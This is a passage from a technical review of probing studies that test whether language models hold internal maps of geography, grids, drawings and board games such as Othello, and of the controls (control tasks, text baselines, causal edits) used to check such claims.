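| Llama-2-70B | Linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |
| | Non-linear | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 |

For the largest model, the linear probe's errors were about 30% of the spread for the world and 80% for New York, where many of the places are obscure. The non-linear probe raised R² by at most 0.02 and did worse in New York, so the hidden states seem to encode the coordinates about as linearly as they could. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Pythia models, which were trained on much less text, scored lower.

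Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name had surprisingly little effect on R², as did hinting that the place was in New York. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R² considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered it somewhat.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a high R² could be misleading, because a model might have only one direction for each country. The probe could then give each direction a weight equal to that country's latitude, placing every city at the centre of its country. The geometry would come from the probe's training labels, not the model. In *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026), a predictor given only each place's true country scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes.

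Gurnee and Tegmark tested how well the probe generalizes by withholding one country at a time from its training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give 50%. For the largest model, this share rose from 7% to 16% when the country was withheld. It rose from 12% to 19% for withheld US states, and from 26% to 43% for withheld New York boroughs, which is not far from chance.

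The probes tended to put a withheld country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They concede that a hierarchy of regions, such as "in Europe" and "in the Alps", could produce the same result. When Barenholtz withheld whole continents, the probes on Llama-2-7B did worse than guessing the average position of all the withheld places. But this is a harsh test, because a probe trained without the Americas has to predict longitudes far outside the range of most of its training data.

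Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. They found several "space neurons" whose activity tracked the real locations of cities, buildings and natural features. The model's training didn't use coordinates as labels, so the probe can't have created the pattern in these neurons. But picking the best matches from a very large number of neurons favours high correlations. A later section covers experiments that changed the activity of such neurons.

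### Marcus's objection

The published version of the study credits the models with "basic ingredients of a world model". An earlier version claimed "literal world models", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected within days of its release. He had little doubt about the results but argued that a model can contain something that correlates with space without representing space. He also passed on several criticisms from the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

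One complaint was that the probe placed dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. These errors don't necessarily mean that the model lacks a representation of space, because a probe that minimises squared error will predict a point between the possible locations when a name is ambiguous. The midpoint between Birmingham in England and Birmingham in Alabama, for example, is in the Atlantic. The model itself may associate the name with both cities but not with anywhere in the ocean.

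Davis also noticed that the decoded longitude runs from −180° to 180° without joining up, a consequence of the variable the researchers chose. The blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three-dimensional coordinates, which have no such break. Its predictions for unseen places were off by an average of 535 miles, measured in a straight line through the Earth. This shows that a linear probe can read positions on a globe, not just on a flat map. The test was somewhat easier than the original because it excluded about 7,000 places for which the model had named the wrong country.

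Davis's most important point is about whether the model uses the positions that the probe finds. He proposed taking a city that the probe puts in the ocean and asking the model how far it is from a correctly placed city. If the answer fits the city's real location, as he was confident it would, the model can't be using the position that the probe found. That result would count against the probe's readout, but the model could still be using a better position that the probe had read badly. Gurnee and Tegmark agree that decoding alone doesn't show use, so the two sides disagree less about the probes than about what counts as a world model.

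### Why word statistics contain a map

Marcus added that the finding wasn't new. Dallas and Austin often appear together in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes. Louwerse and Zwaan had recovered the rough layout of cities from such patterns in 2009, and Konkol and colleagues had predicted coordinates from word vectors in 2017. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

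Barenholtz made the comparison on the same places that Gurnee and Tegmark used. A static word vector summarises which words a word tends to appear with and is the same in every sentence. For each place, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in its name. He also tried entity vectors, one for each Wikipedia article, which distinguish places that share a name. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions within a country.

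| Source of the prediction | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Word vectors already contain much of the information about where places are, so some of Marcus's scepticism is justified. But the comparison depends on the measure. Pythia has about the same R² as the entity vectors but less than half their median error. R² is based on squared errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent can offset much better accuracy elsewhere.

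Barenholtz stresses that most of the language models' advantage lies in putting places in the right country. But when he removed everything in Llama-2-7B's hidden states that he could predict from the country, a new probe ordered places within countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. After he also removed what the word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. The original probe probably missed some of this order because separating countries reduces its total error far more than ordering places within them.

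*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) explains why word statistics make coordinates readable by a linear formula. Word vectors reflect how often two words occur together relative to chance. Karkada and colleagues prove that if this ratio depends only on the distance between places, and the places are evenly spaced, then the vectors for their names vary across the map in waves. Stronger directions in the vectors correspond to longer waves.

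A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate a straight line from west to east. Half a sine wave that rises steadily from one edge to the other already matches a straight line with an R² of 0.99. Adding shorter waves improves the fit, but slowly. On a two-dimensional map, the theory implies that halving the squared error eventually takes about four times as many directions. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that, as probes were given more of the strongest directions, they got the order of places right well before the coordinates.

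Karkada and colleagues calculated the patterns for the 48 contiguous US states numerically because the states are not evenly spaced. The slow variation they predicted from distance alone resembled what they found in word vectors and in a language model's hidden states.

Neighbouring names may not have to appear together. When the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months from their statistics, the word vectors still arranged the months in a circle, because other words that depend on the season, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to restore the order. They expect the same to hold for geography, where many words besides place names are regional.

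This theory is about where the map comes from, not whether the model has one. A comment under *There is a globe in your LLM* notes that some people take the success of simple word vectors to mean that language models have nothing special, but that one could equally infer that word vectors also contain a little information about the world.

### Geographic probes since 2025

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) argue in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that predicting coordinates gives only a limited view of how a model represents geography. A unit active only for places around the Alps would clearly have a spatial pattern, but a probe for latitude might give it almost no weight. They therefore use Moran's I to test whether neighbouring places produce similar activity. It is positive when the activity for neighbouring places tends to fall on the same side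 of the average, and close to zero when location makes no difference.

They applied it to Mistral-7B with about 20,000 place names from Britain, Italy and four US states, and report spatial patterns in features extracted with a sparse autoencoder. Each prompt also named the country, province or state, as in "Verona, New Jersey". This distinguishes places with the same name, but it also gives neighbouring places some of the same words, which can make their hidden states similar for a reason unrelated to a map.

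Researchers can also look for geography without fitting a probe. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) add up the vector differences between a few pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, then rank other texts by how closely they align with the result. They report that this recovers meaningful spatial structure, and it works on commercial embedding models that return only a final vector. The method ranks texts without giving coordinates, but it uses so few examples that there is little opportunity to memorise a map.

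Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, probed three open models before and after fine-tuning. They trained the models to describe the surroundings of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. Some versions received each listing's location as latitude and longitude in text, and others received it as a vector designed to represent its position in continuous space. Probes predicted the coordinates more accurately from the fine-tuned models than from the originals. These probes were neural networks, so we can't tell whether the coordinates became easier to read linearly.

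The researchers also withheld whole regions of each city, which changed the ranking of the methods. For GPT-OSS in Los Angeles, the text and vector versions described familiar locations about equally well, with similarity scores of 0.558 and 0.556. In the withheld regions, the vector version scored 0.552 and the text version 0.533, while copying descriptions from the four nearest known locations scored 0.521. The differences are small, but the vector version also did better in most of the other comparisons. This advantage could have gone unnoticed if neighbouring listings had been mixed between the training and test data.

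The highest score comes from a model trained on routes instead of prose. Beckmann and colleagues fitted a ridge probe to one of the Manhattan taxi models' representations of street intersections. On the held-out 20% of intersections, R² was 0.988 for both latitude and longitude. The same probe scored 0.534 and 0.474 on an untrained model with random weights, so a probe can recover part of the layout even when the model has learned nothing. The next section explains how to control for this. Beckmann and colleagues add that this test doesn't show whether the model uses the coordinates.

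### Agent and goal on a 5×5 grid

Most of these studies probe places that the models had met in training. When a prompt describes a new grid, the model has to work out the positions from the text in front of it. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, tested this with a 5×5 grid that contained an agent and a goal. The model chose one step at a time and had ten steps to reach the goal. There were no obstacles. Martorell described the same grids in six formats:

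| Type | Formats | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | JSON, chess notation | The coordinates of the agent and the goal |
| Topographic | Symbol grid, word grid | One symbol or word per cell, laid out as a grid |
| Textual | Row description, column description | Sentences about the grid |

He ran 100 games for each format on six Llama 3 models with 1 to 90 billion weights. Except with JSON, the two smallest models succeeded about 10% of the time, roughly as often as random moves. The two largest succeeded at least 74% of the time in every format, and the 90B model reached 98% with JSON. The format mattered most for the mid-sized models. Llama-3.1-8B reached the goal in 66% of games with JSON and 30% with the symbol grid, but in fewer than 20% with the word grid or the column descriptions.

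Martorell then probed the 8B model. For each layer and format, a linear probe predicted whether each of the 25 cells contained the agent and whether it contained the goal, giving 50 yes-or-no values. Accuracy peaked around layer 5 for the Cartesian and textual formats and around layer 10 for the topographic ones, which suggests that the model needs more layers to interpret a drawn grid. In every layer and format, the probes did better than probes fitted to shuffled grids.

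The comparison with shuffled labels is weaker than it seems. Each format supplied 50 games of 3 to 10 steps, or at most 500 examples, for hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The regression had no penalty, and all 192 probes fitted their training data perfectly. A probe that fits shuffled labels perfectly will usually predict new cases very badly. The shuffled probes did have very negative R² values, so they were easy to beat. Steps from the same game also share a goal and much of their text. The published description gives no indication that they were kept on the same side of the train-test split, so some test examples may have closely resembled training examples.

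Probes trained on one format mostly failed on the others. Some R² values were so low that Martorell cut off the chart's colour scale at −15. R² dropped much less between formats of the same type, such as JSON and chess notation. The model may therefore represent the grid differently in each type of format. But hidden states for a symbol grid may also differ from those for JSON by a constant amount. This would shift every prediction and could make R² very negative even if the spatial directions were the same. Measuring correlations, or subtracting each format's average hidden state before applying the probe, would help to separate these possibilities.

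Martorell looked for signals shared across the six formats by testing each unit, meaning each number in the hidden state, separately. No unit tracked the same cell in all six formats, but 448 units correlated with the agent's horizontal position in every format, 258 with its vertical position and 373 with whether it was at the border. Martorell suggests that the model encodes position along two axes rather than with a separate unit for each place.

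The absence of cell units is weak evidence for this, because each cell had only about 6 to 20 examples and the statistical threshold was 25 times stricter than for the axes. The axis units also need checking, because Martorell counted a unit if its correlation was significant in every format, apparently without requiring the same sign. A unit's activation could therefore rise from left to right in JSON but fall in a symbol grid, and the unit would still be counted.

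The decoding results did not closely follow the model's performance. The probes beat the shuffled baseline even in formats where the model usually failed to reach the goal, so having the positions available was not enough to choose good moves. Performance more closely matched the number of units that correlated with whether the chosen move brought the agent nearer to the goal. These units were most common with JSON, the model's best format, and generally least common with the textual descriptions. Some of them may reflect something simpler, such as conversation length, since failed games run for all ten steps and contain more bad moves.

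Of these units, 286 were significant in all six formats, mostly in the middle layers. They were somewhat more active when the model read everyday spatial questions than when it read other questions. When Martorell silenced these 286 units, the success rate with JSON was 55%, compared with 59% for the intact model, a difference that could easily be chance in 100 games. When he silenced the units that tracked the agent's position, the success rate was 62%. He also silenced every unit that correlated with good moves in JSON, but these made up 59.7% of all units, and the model stopped producing coherent answers.

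## Checking that a probe reads the model and not the prompt

A probe can predict positions well even if the model has no spatial representation. The probe is trained, so it may learn the task from its own training examples. It may also detect words from the prompt that give away the answer and that the model has only retained in its hidden states. These problems need different controls, and a probe that passes one kind can still fail the other.

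| Control | When it helps most | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels for each item (a control task) | The same words or cells appear in the training and test data | Whether the words of the prompt give the answer |
| A smaller probe | The probe has hidden layers or few examples | Whether it misses a non-linear pattern |
| An untrained copy of the model | The network's structure may preserve the input by itself | Whether training added word meanings or a layout |
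| The embedding layer | The meanings of single words may be enough | Whether the model combined words without using a layout |
| A text baseline | The prompt states or implies the answer | Whether a better baseline would match the probe |
| New wording in the test set | A few fixed words state the answer | Whether the model uses what the probe reads |
| An encoding probe | Several related variables could explain the score | Whether the model uses any of them |

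### How much a probe can learn by itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that use the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model, to assign each word to one of 45 grammatical categories. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same in every sentence. These categories are unrelated to anything ELMo learned, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's category. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

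| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real categories, but it learned the random ones almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo encodes the real categories. Shrinking the network to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

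On a grid, the control task can use cells in place of words. In the imaginary model from the first section, where each of 25 cells has its own direction, a linear probe reads the true column with an R² of 1. It also reads columns assigned to the cells at random perfectly, so selectivity is 0. Suppose instead that a model's hidden states contain only a row number and a column number. The true column still gives an R² of 1, but random columns give about 0.08 on average, because two numbers can fit 25 random values only by luck. Selectivity is then about 0.92, which shows an order in the hidden states that the R² for the true column could not show by itself.

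This is a harder test than the one Martorell used on the 5×5 grids in the previous section, which shuffled the labels of individual examples. After that kind of shuffle, the same cell has different labels in different examples, so memorising the labels doesn't help the probe on the test set.

The random labels should be assigned based on whatever shortcut the probe could exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning leads to the right answer when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position one random label, and another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. The probes beat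 the second control by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Maze studies need a similar precaution, since a probe for the distance to the goal might only count the moves so far.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts. The probe scored 74% on random categories, which made it look like the least selective method, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Hidden states that identify each word clearly also make random labels easier to learn. The imaginary model with 25 separate directions has a selectivity of 0 even though it represents which cell is which.

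*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Memorising labels adds to the bit count, so the measure penalises it without any tuning of the probe's size.

Probe size also affects spatial results. In *Lost in Space*, Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024) probed a component that compresses image features for a language model. The probe's score at locating a described object rose from 19.9 with one layer to 25.0 with two and 34.5 with four. They infer that the larger probes develop some of the spatial understanding themselves. A non-linear pattern in the component could produce the same rise, and a control task for each probe would help distinguish the two explanations. The paper also gives the same four-layer score, 34.49, for a related component whose one-layer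 score was 30.26, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

### What the prompt already gives away

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. Even if they do, the property could be just a word in the prompt.

A text baseline, which predicts the layout from the prompt alone, can help test whether a probe reads the model and not the prompt. A model computes its hidden states from the prompt, so they can't contain more information about the layout than the prompt does. A baseline that could run any program on the text would therefore always do at least as well as the probe, so the probe should be compared with simple predictors. If a linear probe beats them, the model has probably extracted some of the layout itself.

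Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the R² that a chosen set of simple inputs achieves, and the ceiling is the highest R² that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe's share of it is

(probe R² − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's experiments, which was not about space, a change in the data lowered a probe's R² from 0.64 to 0.40. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe's share of the range between them rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. The data became less informative, but the hidden states captured about as much of what was left. A probe that scores lower on large mazes than on small ones could mislead us in the same way.

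Garg also re-examined four influential probing studies of language models, including work on geography and on the Othello board. Some of the studies' claims hold when measured against a baseline computed from the input text alone, but the text largely explains the results behind others.

More than one baseline is worth trying. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes models for a text's authorship, uses four: short runs of characters, single words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as text length, and the average of the text's input embeddings. Static word vectors can also be a strong baseline. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), with one kind of linear probe, Word2Vec predicted the coordinates of cities better than GPT-2 and the smaller version of BERT, but not as well as the larger version. The comparison should also account for size, because a hidden state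 has thousands of numbers and a typical word vector has only 300. Barenholtz therefore also ran the comparison on place names with every representation reduced to 300 numbers.

Probing an untrained model shows how much a probe can recover from the network's structure. Random weights scramble the input without destroying it, which is why a probe on the untrained taxi model in the previous section could still recover about half the variance in the coordinates. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with a random network that received ELMo's trained word vectors. Probe accuracy was 96.6% on the trained layer and 96.3% on the random network, but selectivity was 31.4 and 20.6, so the probe on the trained layer seems to have relied less on recognising individual words. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't prove that training added nothing.

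The embedding layer contains the model's vectors for the tokens before any attention. Unlike an untrained copy of the model, it includes the word meanings the model has learned. Researchers should average these vectors over the whole prompt, because the last token's vector usually contains nothing about the earlier words. A probe on that vector alone would score near chance, and the later layers would then look impressive even if attention had only copied one word forward.

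It is often better to write prompts whose surface wording doesn't give away the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) wrote prompts that described an ant's moves on a grid and then proposed a right or wrong final position. Every wrong position was the right answer to another prompt, so a classifier that saw only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500, which is chance. A probe on the hidden states reached 0.70 with two or three moves but only 0.58 on longer paths. Villuri and colleagues conclude that on the longer paths the model had essentially no internal judgment of whether the position was right.

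Comparing different tasks causes a similar problem, because a probe can tell them apart by their vocabulary. The probes in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) use only navigation instructions, all in the same format. They predict, for instance, whether someone who follows the instructions ends up ahead of or behind the start. A simulator supplies the labels, and its answers matched the benchmark's on all 250 items. Always guessing the more common answer would be right 67% of the time, so a probe has to beat that.

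### Predicting the hidden states from the layout

A probe for a shape's column may succeed because the column is related to something else, such as the answer word. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) address this in *Beyond Decodability* with an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction, using ridge regression to reconstruct the hidden states from a full set of known features. They then leave out one group of features, refit the probe and measure how much the unexplained variance increases. It barely increases if the remaining features carry the same information.

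The main examples come from speech models. In one model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, yet leaving out the speech-sound features harmed the reconstruction more than leaving out the speaker features. After fine-tuning on speaker identification, a probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, but those sounds explained almost none of the variance there. A feature can therefore be easy to decode even if it makes up very little of a hidden state.

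For a model fine-tuned on drawings, we could try to reconstruct the hidden states from character counts, the answer label, and the rows and columns of both shapes. If leaving out the rows and columns did not make the reconstruction worse, a column probe's earlier success would be weak evidence for an internal map of space.

Shen and colleagues note that their results depend on which features they included and how detailed each group was, and that a linear reconstruction can miss non-linear patterns. The method also doesn't show what the model uses, since a direction that explains 1% of the variance could still determine the answer.

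### Eight models before they start to draw

Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) used many of these controls in *Autoregressive Mosaics* to study whether a model plans a picture before drawing it. In their benchmark, AM-Bench, models write short programs that draw on a 24×24 canvas. They tested eight open models trained on text and code, with 8 to 34 billion weights. When the prompt gave the position and size of every shape, each model's median drawing was a perfect match, but average ratings on open-ended prompts ranged from 1.75 to 3.57 out of 5, so the differences in ratings probably reflect composition more than coding ability.

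The test for a plan used each model's hidden states on up to 145 open-ended prompts, recorded before the model wrote any code. A ridge probe used these states to predict a 6×6 map of the canvas. The target for each cell was the share of the model's own drawings for that prompt that used the cell.

An earlier version used a single drawing per prompt as the target, which left a probe little room to beat the text baseline. The baseline scored 0.625, and even the average of a model's own drawings predicted the single drawing with a score of only 0.688. In four models the two scores differed by less than 0.05, so a failed probe would have provided almost no evidence about them.

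The text baseline used the words of the prompt, giving more weight to rarer words. With the new target, the probe beat this baseline in all eight models. R² rose by 0.164 on average, with gains from 0.130 for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B to 0.205 for Gemma 2 9B. When the researchers paired the hidden states with the wrong prompts, R² fell to about zero. The embedding layer scored 0.132 on average and the text baseline 0.149, so the gain depends on what the models compute after the embeddings.

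The prompt may imply much the same layout to any model, so the gain does not show that a model has planned its own picture. Nedungadi and colleagues checked this by fitting each model's probe to the drawings of the other seven. Only Gemma 2 9B's probe predicted its own model's drawings best, and on average a probe's R² was just 0.015 higher for its own model's drawings than for the other models' drawings.

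For two models, they then split the target into the shared layout, which is the average of the other seven models' drawings, and the model's own deviation from that average. To estimate a ceiling, they divided each model's drawings in half and measured how well one half predicted the other.

| Model | Target | Text baseline R² | Probe R² | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | Its full layout | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.955 |
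| | Shared layout | 0.289 | 0.550 | – |
| | Its own deviation | −0.014 | 0.005 | 0.883 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Its full layout | 0.085 | 0.306 | 0.978 |
| | Shared layout | 0.293 | 0.573 | – |
| | Its own deviation | −0.029 | −0.005 | 0.941 |

For GLM-4 32B's full layout, the probe captured (0.318 − 0.121) ÷ (0.955 − 0.121), or about 24% of the headroom. All of this seems to come from the shared layout. The model's own deviation from that layout was consistent enough across its drawings for a ceiling of 0.883, but the probe explained practically none of it. The probe beat the text baseline by 0.019 on this target only because the baseline was below zero, and the researchers rightly don't count that as decoding.

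The researchers conclude that the models encode the generic layout a prompt implies and settle the details while drawing. The evidence supports the first claim well, but the second rests on a failed linear probe trained on at most 145 prompts, which could have missed a non-linear or very subtle plan. A model's drawing habits also follow from its weights and the prompt, so they are in a sense fixed before it starts, even if no hidden state contains the finished picture in a readable form.

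### What the displaced shapes show

Nedungadi and colleagues also tested how GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B responded to a misplaced shape. They cut off a model's program after its first drawing command and added the model's own next command, either unchanged or with its coordinates edited so that the shape landed in an empty part of the original picture.

The clearest results came from pictures that were complete at this point. With the unchanged command, GLM-4 32B kept drawing 43.8% of the time and Gemma 2 27B 2.5%. Displacing the shape raised these rates to 84.6% and 41.2%, while a smaller displacement, typically 4 pixels instead of 9, raised them by only 8 and 16 percentage points. The edits changed only digits, so the models must respond to the coordinates in the code.

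The test doesn't show that the models use the layout found by the probe, because it changed the program's text and not the hidden states. It also leaves open whether the models had a plan. The researchers had expected a model with a plan to treat the displaced shape as an error, and a model without one to treat it like the original. The models did react to the displacement, yet the researchers interpret this as evidence that the models build the picture step by step. Both explanations fit, since a misplaced shape can make the picture look unfinished, and a model with no plan could react to that. We might expect a model with a plan to redraw the shape in its original place. Gemma 2 27B drew there more often after the displacement, but GLM-4 32B did not.

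### Decoding a relation that the prompt states

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* reaches a bolder conclusion with fewer controls. The researchers combined 61 household objects and six relations into sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They then trained probes to identify the relation from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's hidden states at the last token before the full stop. At all three reported layers, linear probes had an accuracy of 1.00 and non-linear probes scored 0.97 to 1.00.

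Every sentence states the relation that the probe has to identify. A text baseline that searches for "above" or "below" would also score 1.00, so no probe could beat it. The researchers tested the probes on objects that were not in the training data, but they used the same relation words. Their result shows that information about the relation word reaches the end of the sentence, which could happen even if the model didn't represent where the objects are.

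A better test would have the probe predict which object is higher. "The cup is above the table" and "The table is above the cup" contain the same words, so a baseline that ignores word order can do no better than chance. Adding "The table is below the cup" would also prevent the probe from relying on a single relation word.

The study also claims that opposite relations point in opposite directions and that directions add up. To test the second claim, the researchers added the average hidden states for "above" and "right" and compared the sum with the average for "diagonally above and right". They used the cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Over four such diagonals, the average cosine was 0.395 in the original space, which corresponds to an angle of about 67°. It rose to 0.993, or about 7°, after they projected the vectors onto the few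 axes along which the probe directions varied most.

We can calculate how much of this rise the projection would produce by itself. Think of the diagonal as an arrow of length 1. With a cosine of 0.395, it extends 0.395 along the predicted sum and 0.919 at right angles to it. The hidden states have 3,072 dimensions. If the mismatch is random, it spreads over the other 3,071, with about 0.017 in each. Projecting onto a plane that contains the predicted sum keeps only one of those dimensions, and the cosine becomes

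0.395 ÷ √(0.395² + 0.017²) ≈ 0.999

If the mismatch were purely random, the match would therefore be even better than the published 0.993. The projection removes nearly all of the disagreement, so the 0.993 adds little to the 0.395. The agreement was weaker in three dimensions, where some diagonals were still up to 34° from the predicted direction after projection.

The researchers could reply that projection alone can't produce the match. Unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018, so 0.395 is far above chance. Unrelated directions would also point at random angles after projection onto a plane. If the four pairs were independent, the chance that all of them would come within 8.4° of each other, as they did, would be about 1 in 200,000. The researchers could add that it makes sense to look for space in only a few dimensions of a hidden state, because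 it has to hold much more than position.

This is good evidence that the match is not an accident of projection, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the phrases share words. If we represent each phrase only by its word counts, "diagonally above and right" contains "above", "right" and two other words, so its cosine with the sum of "above" and "right" is 2 ÷ (√2 × √4), or 0.71. Word counts don't encode spatial relations, yet this cosine is higher than the one for the unprojected hidden states. Static word vectors show similar arithmetic, as in king − man + woman ≈ queen. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) explains this by the statistics of which words occur together, and notes that the pattern survives even when those word pairs are removed from the text.

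The evidence for opposites has a similar weakness. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite, left and right scored 0.96 at layer 24, above and below scored 0.45, and in front and behind scored only 0.11. After projection, all three pairs scored about 0.98 or higher. The projection keeps the axes along which the directions differ and tends to drop what they have in common. This would always turn two directions of equal length into exact opposites, even if they started at right angles, though the effect is weaker with six directions.

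The most interesting result is that the hidden states for the first object cluster by relation, and those for the second object form roughly a mirror image. Copying the relation word to both objects would not obviously produce this pattern. But in the basic sentence, the first object comes before the relation word, so its hidden state there can't depend on the relation. The clusters must come from a later mention or another token, and it is unclear from the study which.

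### Steering towards a word or moving an object

The same study also tried steering. The researchers added one of the projected directions to the hidden state of the last token, asked the model where the object was, and counted a success if the answer contained the intended relation. They made 100 attempts for each relation:

| Relation | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
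| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Overall, 74.3% of attempts succeeded, which the researchers take as evidence that the model uses the spatial representation. They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens, but "to the left of" also has several tokens and always worked, while "behind" is a single word and almost never did. A better explanation may be that "in front" and "behind" are only weakly opposed in the original space, so a single axis can't represent both well.

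The successes are also hard to interpret, because the intended relation and the expected answer are the same word. Adding a direction that makes "above" more likely would produce "above" even if the model's representation of the objects stayed the same. The study reports no comparison with such a direction, or with random ones. Models can favour spatial words regardless of the scene, as in the image experiments by Ma and colleagues. When the added option was an irrelevant word, it accounted for only 1.3% of the errors, a far smaller share than when it was a spatial word.

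Asking about the relation in both directions would help to separate the two explanations. Suppose the prompt places the cup above the table and we steer towards "below". If steering has changed where the model represents the cup, the model should answer "below" when asked where the cup is relative to the table, and "above" when asked where the table is relative to the cup. If steering has only made the word "below" more likely, the model should tend to answer "below" to both questions.

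## Testing whether the model uses the spatial information

A probe can pass every control in the previous section and still find information that makes no difference to the answer. Whatever one layer writes to the residual stream stays readable until a later layer cancels it, so a shape's column may remain in the hidden state after the model has finished using it. The column may also be a by-product of another calculation. Or the model may store the position in two ways and use the one that the probe didn't find.

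Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, give a clear example of models encoding information without using it. They used GRPO to train small language models on tic-tac-toe, then showed them boards that no real game can produce, such as one with five Xs and a single O. Probes separated these boards perfectly from legal ones in every layer, but the models responded to both with ordinary moves. Training had never rewarded a different response to impossible boards, so the models did not learn to use the distinction.

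Causal interventions can show whether a model uses a piece of information. The best-known early example is Othello-GPT.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the training data left out every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible first moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

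They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least about 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

To test whether the model used this board, the researchers changed the colour of one disc in the model's internal representation. They adjusted the last token's hidden state until the probe decoded the altered board from it, let the model compute the next layer, and repeated the edit at each layer up to the last. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's N most probable moves and counted the wrong and missing ones. Over 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game can reach, the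 average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No such board appeared in training, so the model can't have been recalling a similar game.

In one published example, the researchers changed a disc at one layer, but the next layer changed it back. The reversals stopped only after they repeated the edit at later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing a single layer still had some effect, and compares the hidden state to scratch paper on which many layers read and write. A failed edit at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the information there.

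Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the model represents the board linearly after all. It records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether the disc is black. A linear probe for black would have to reverse its weights after every turn, but its weights are fixed. Probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75% for probes of the actual colours. This also made the representation simpler to edit. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" at every layer reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

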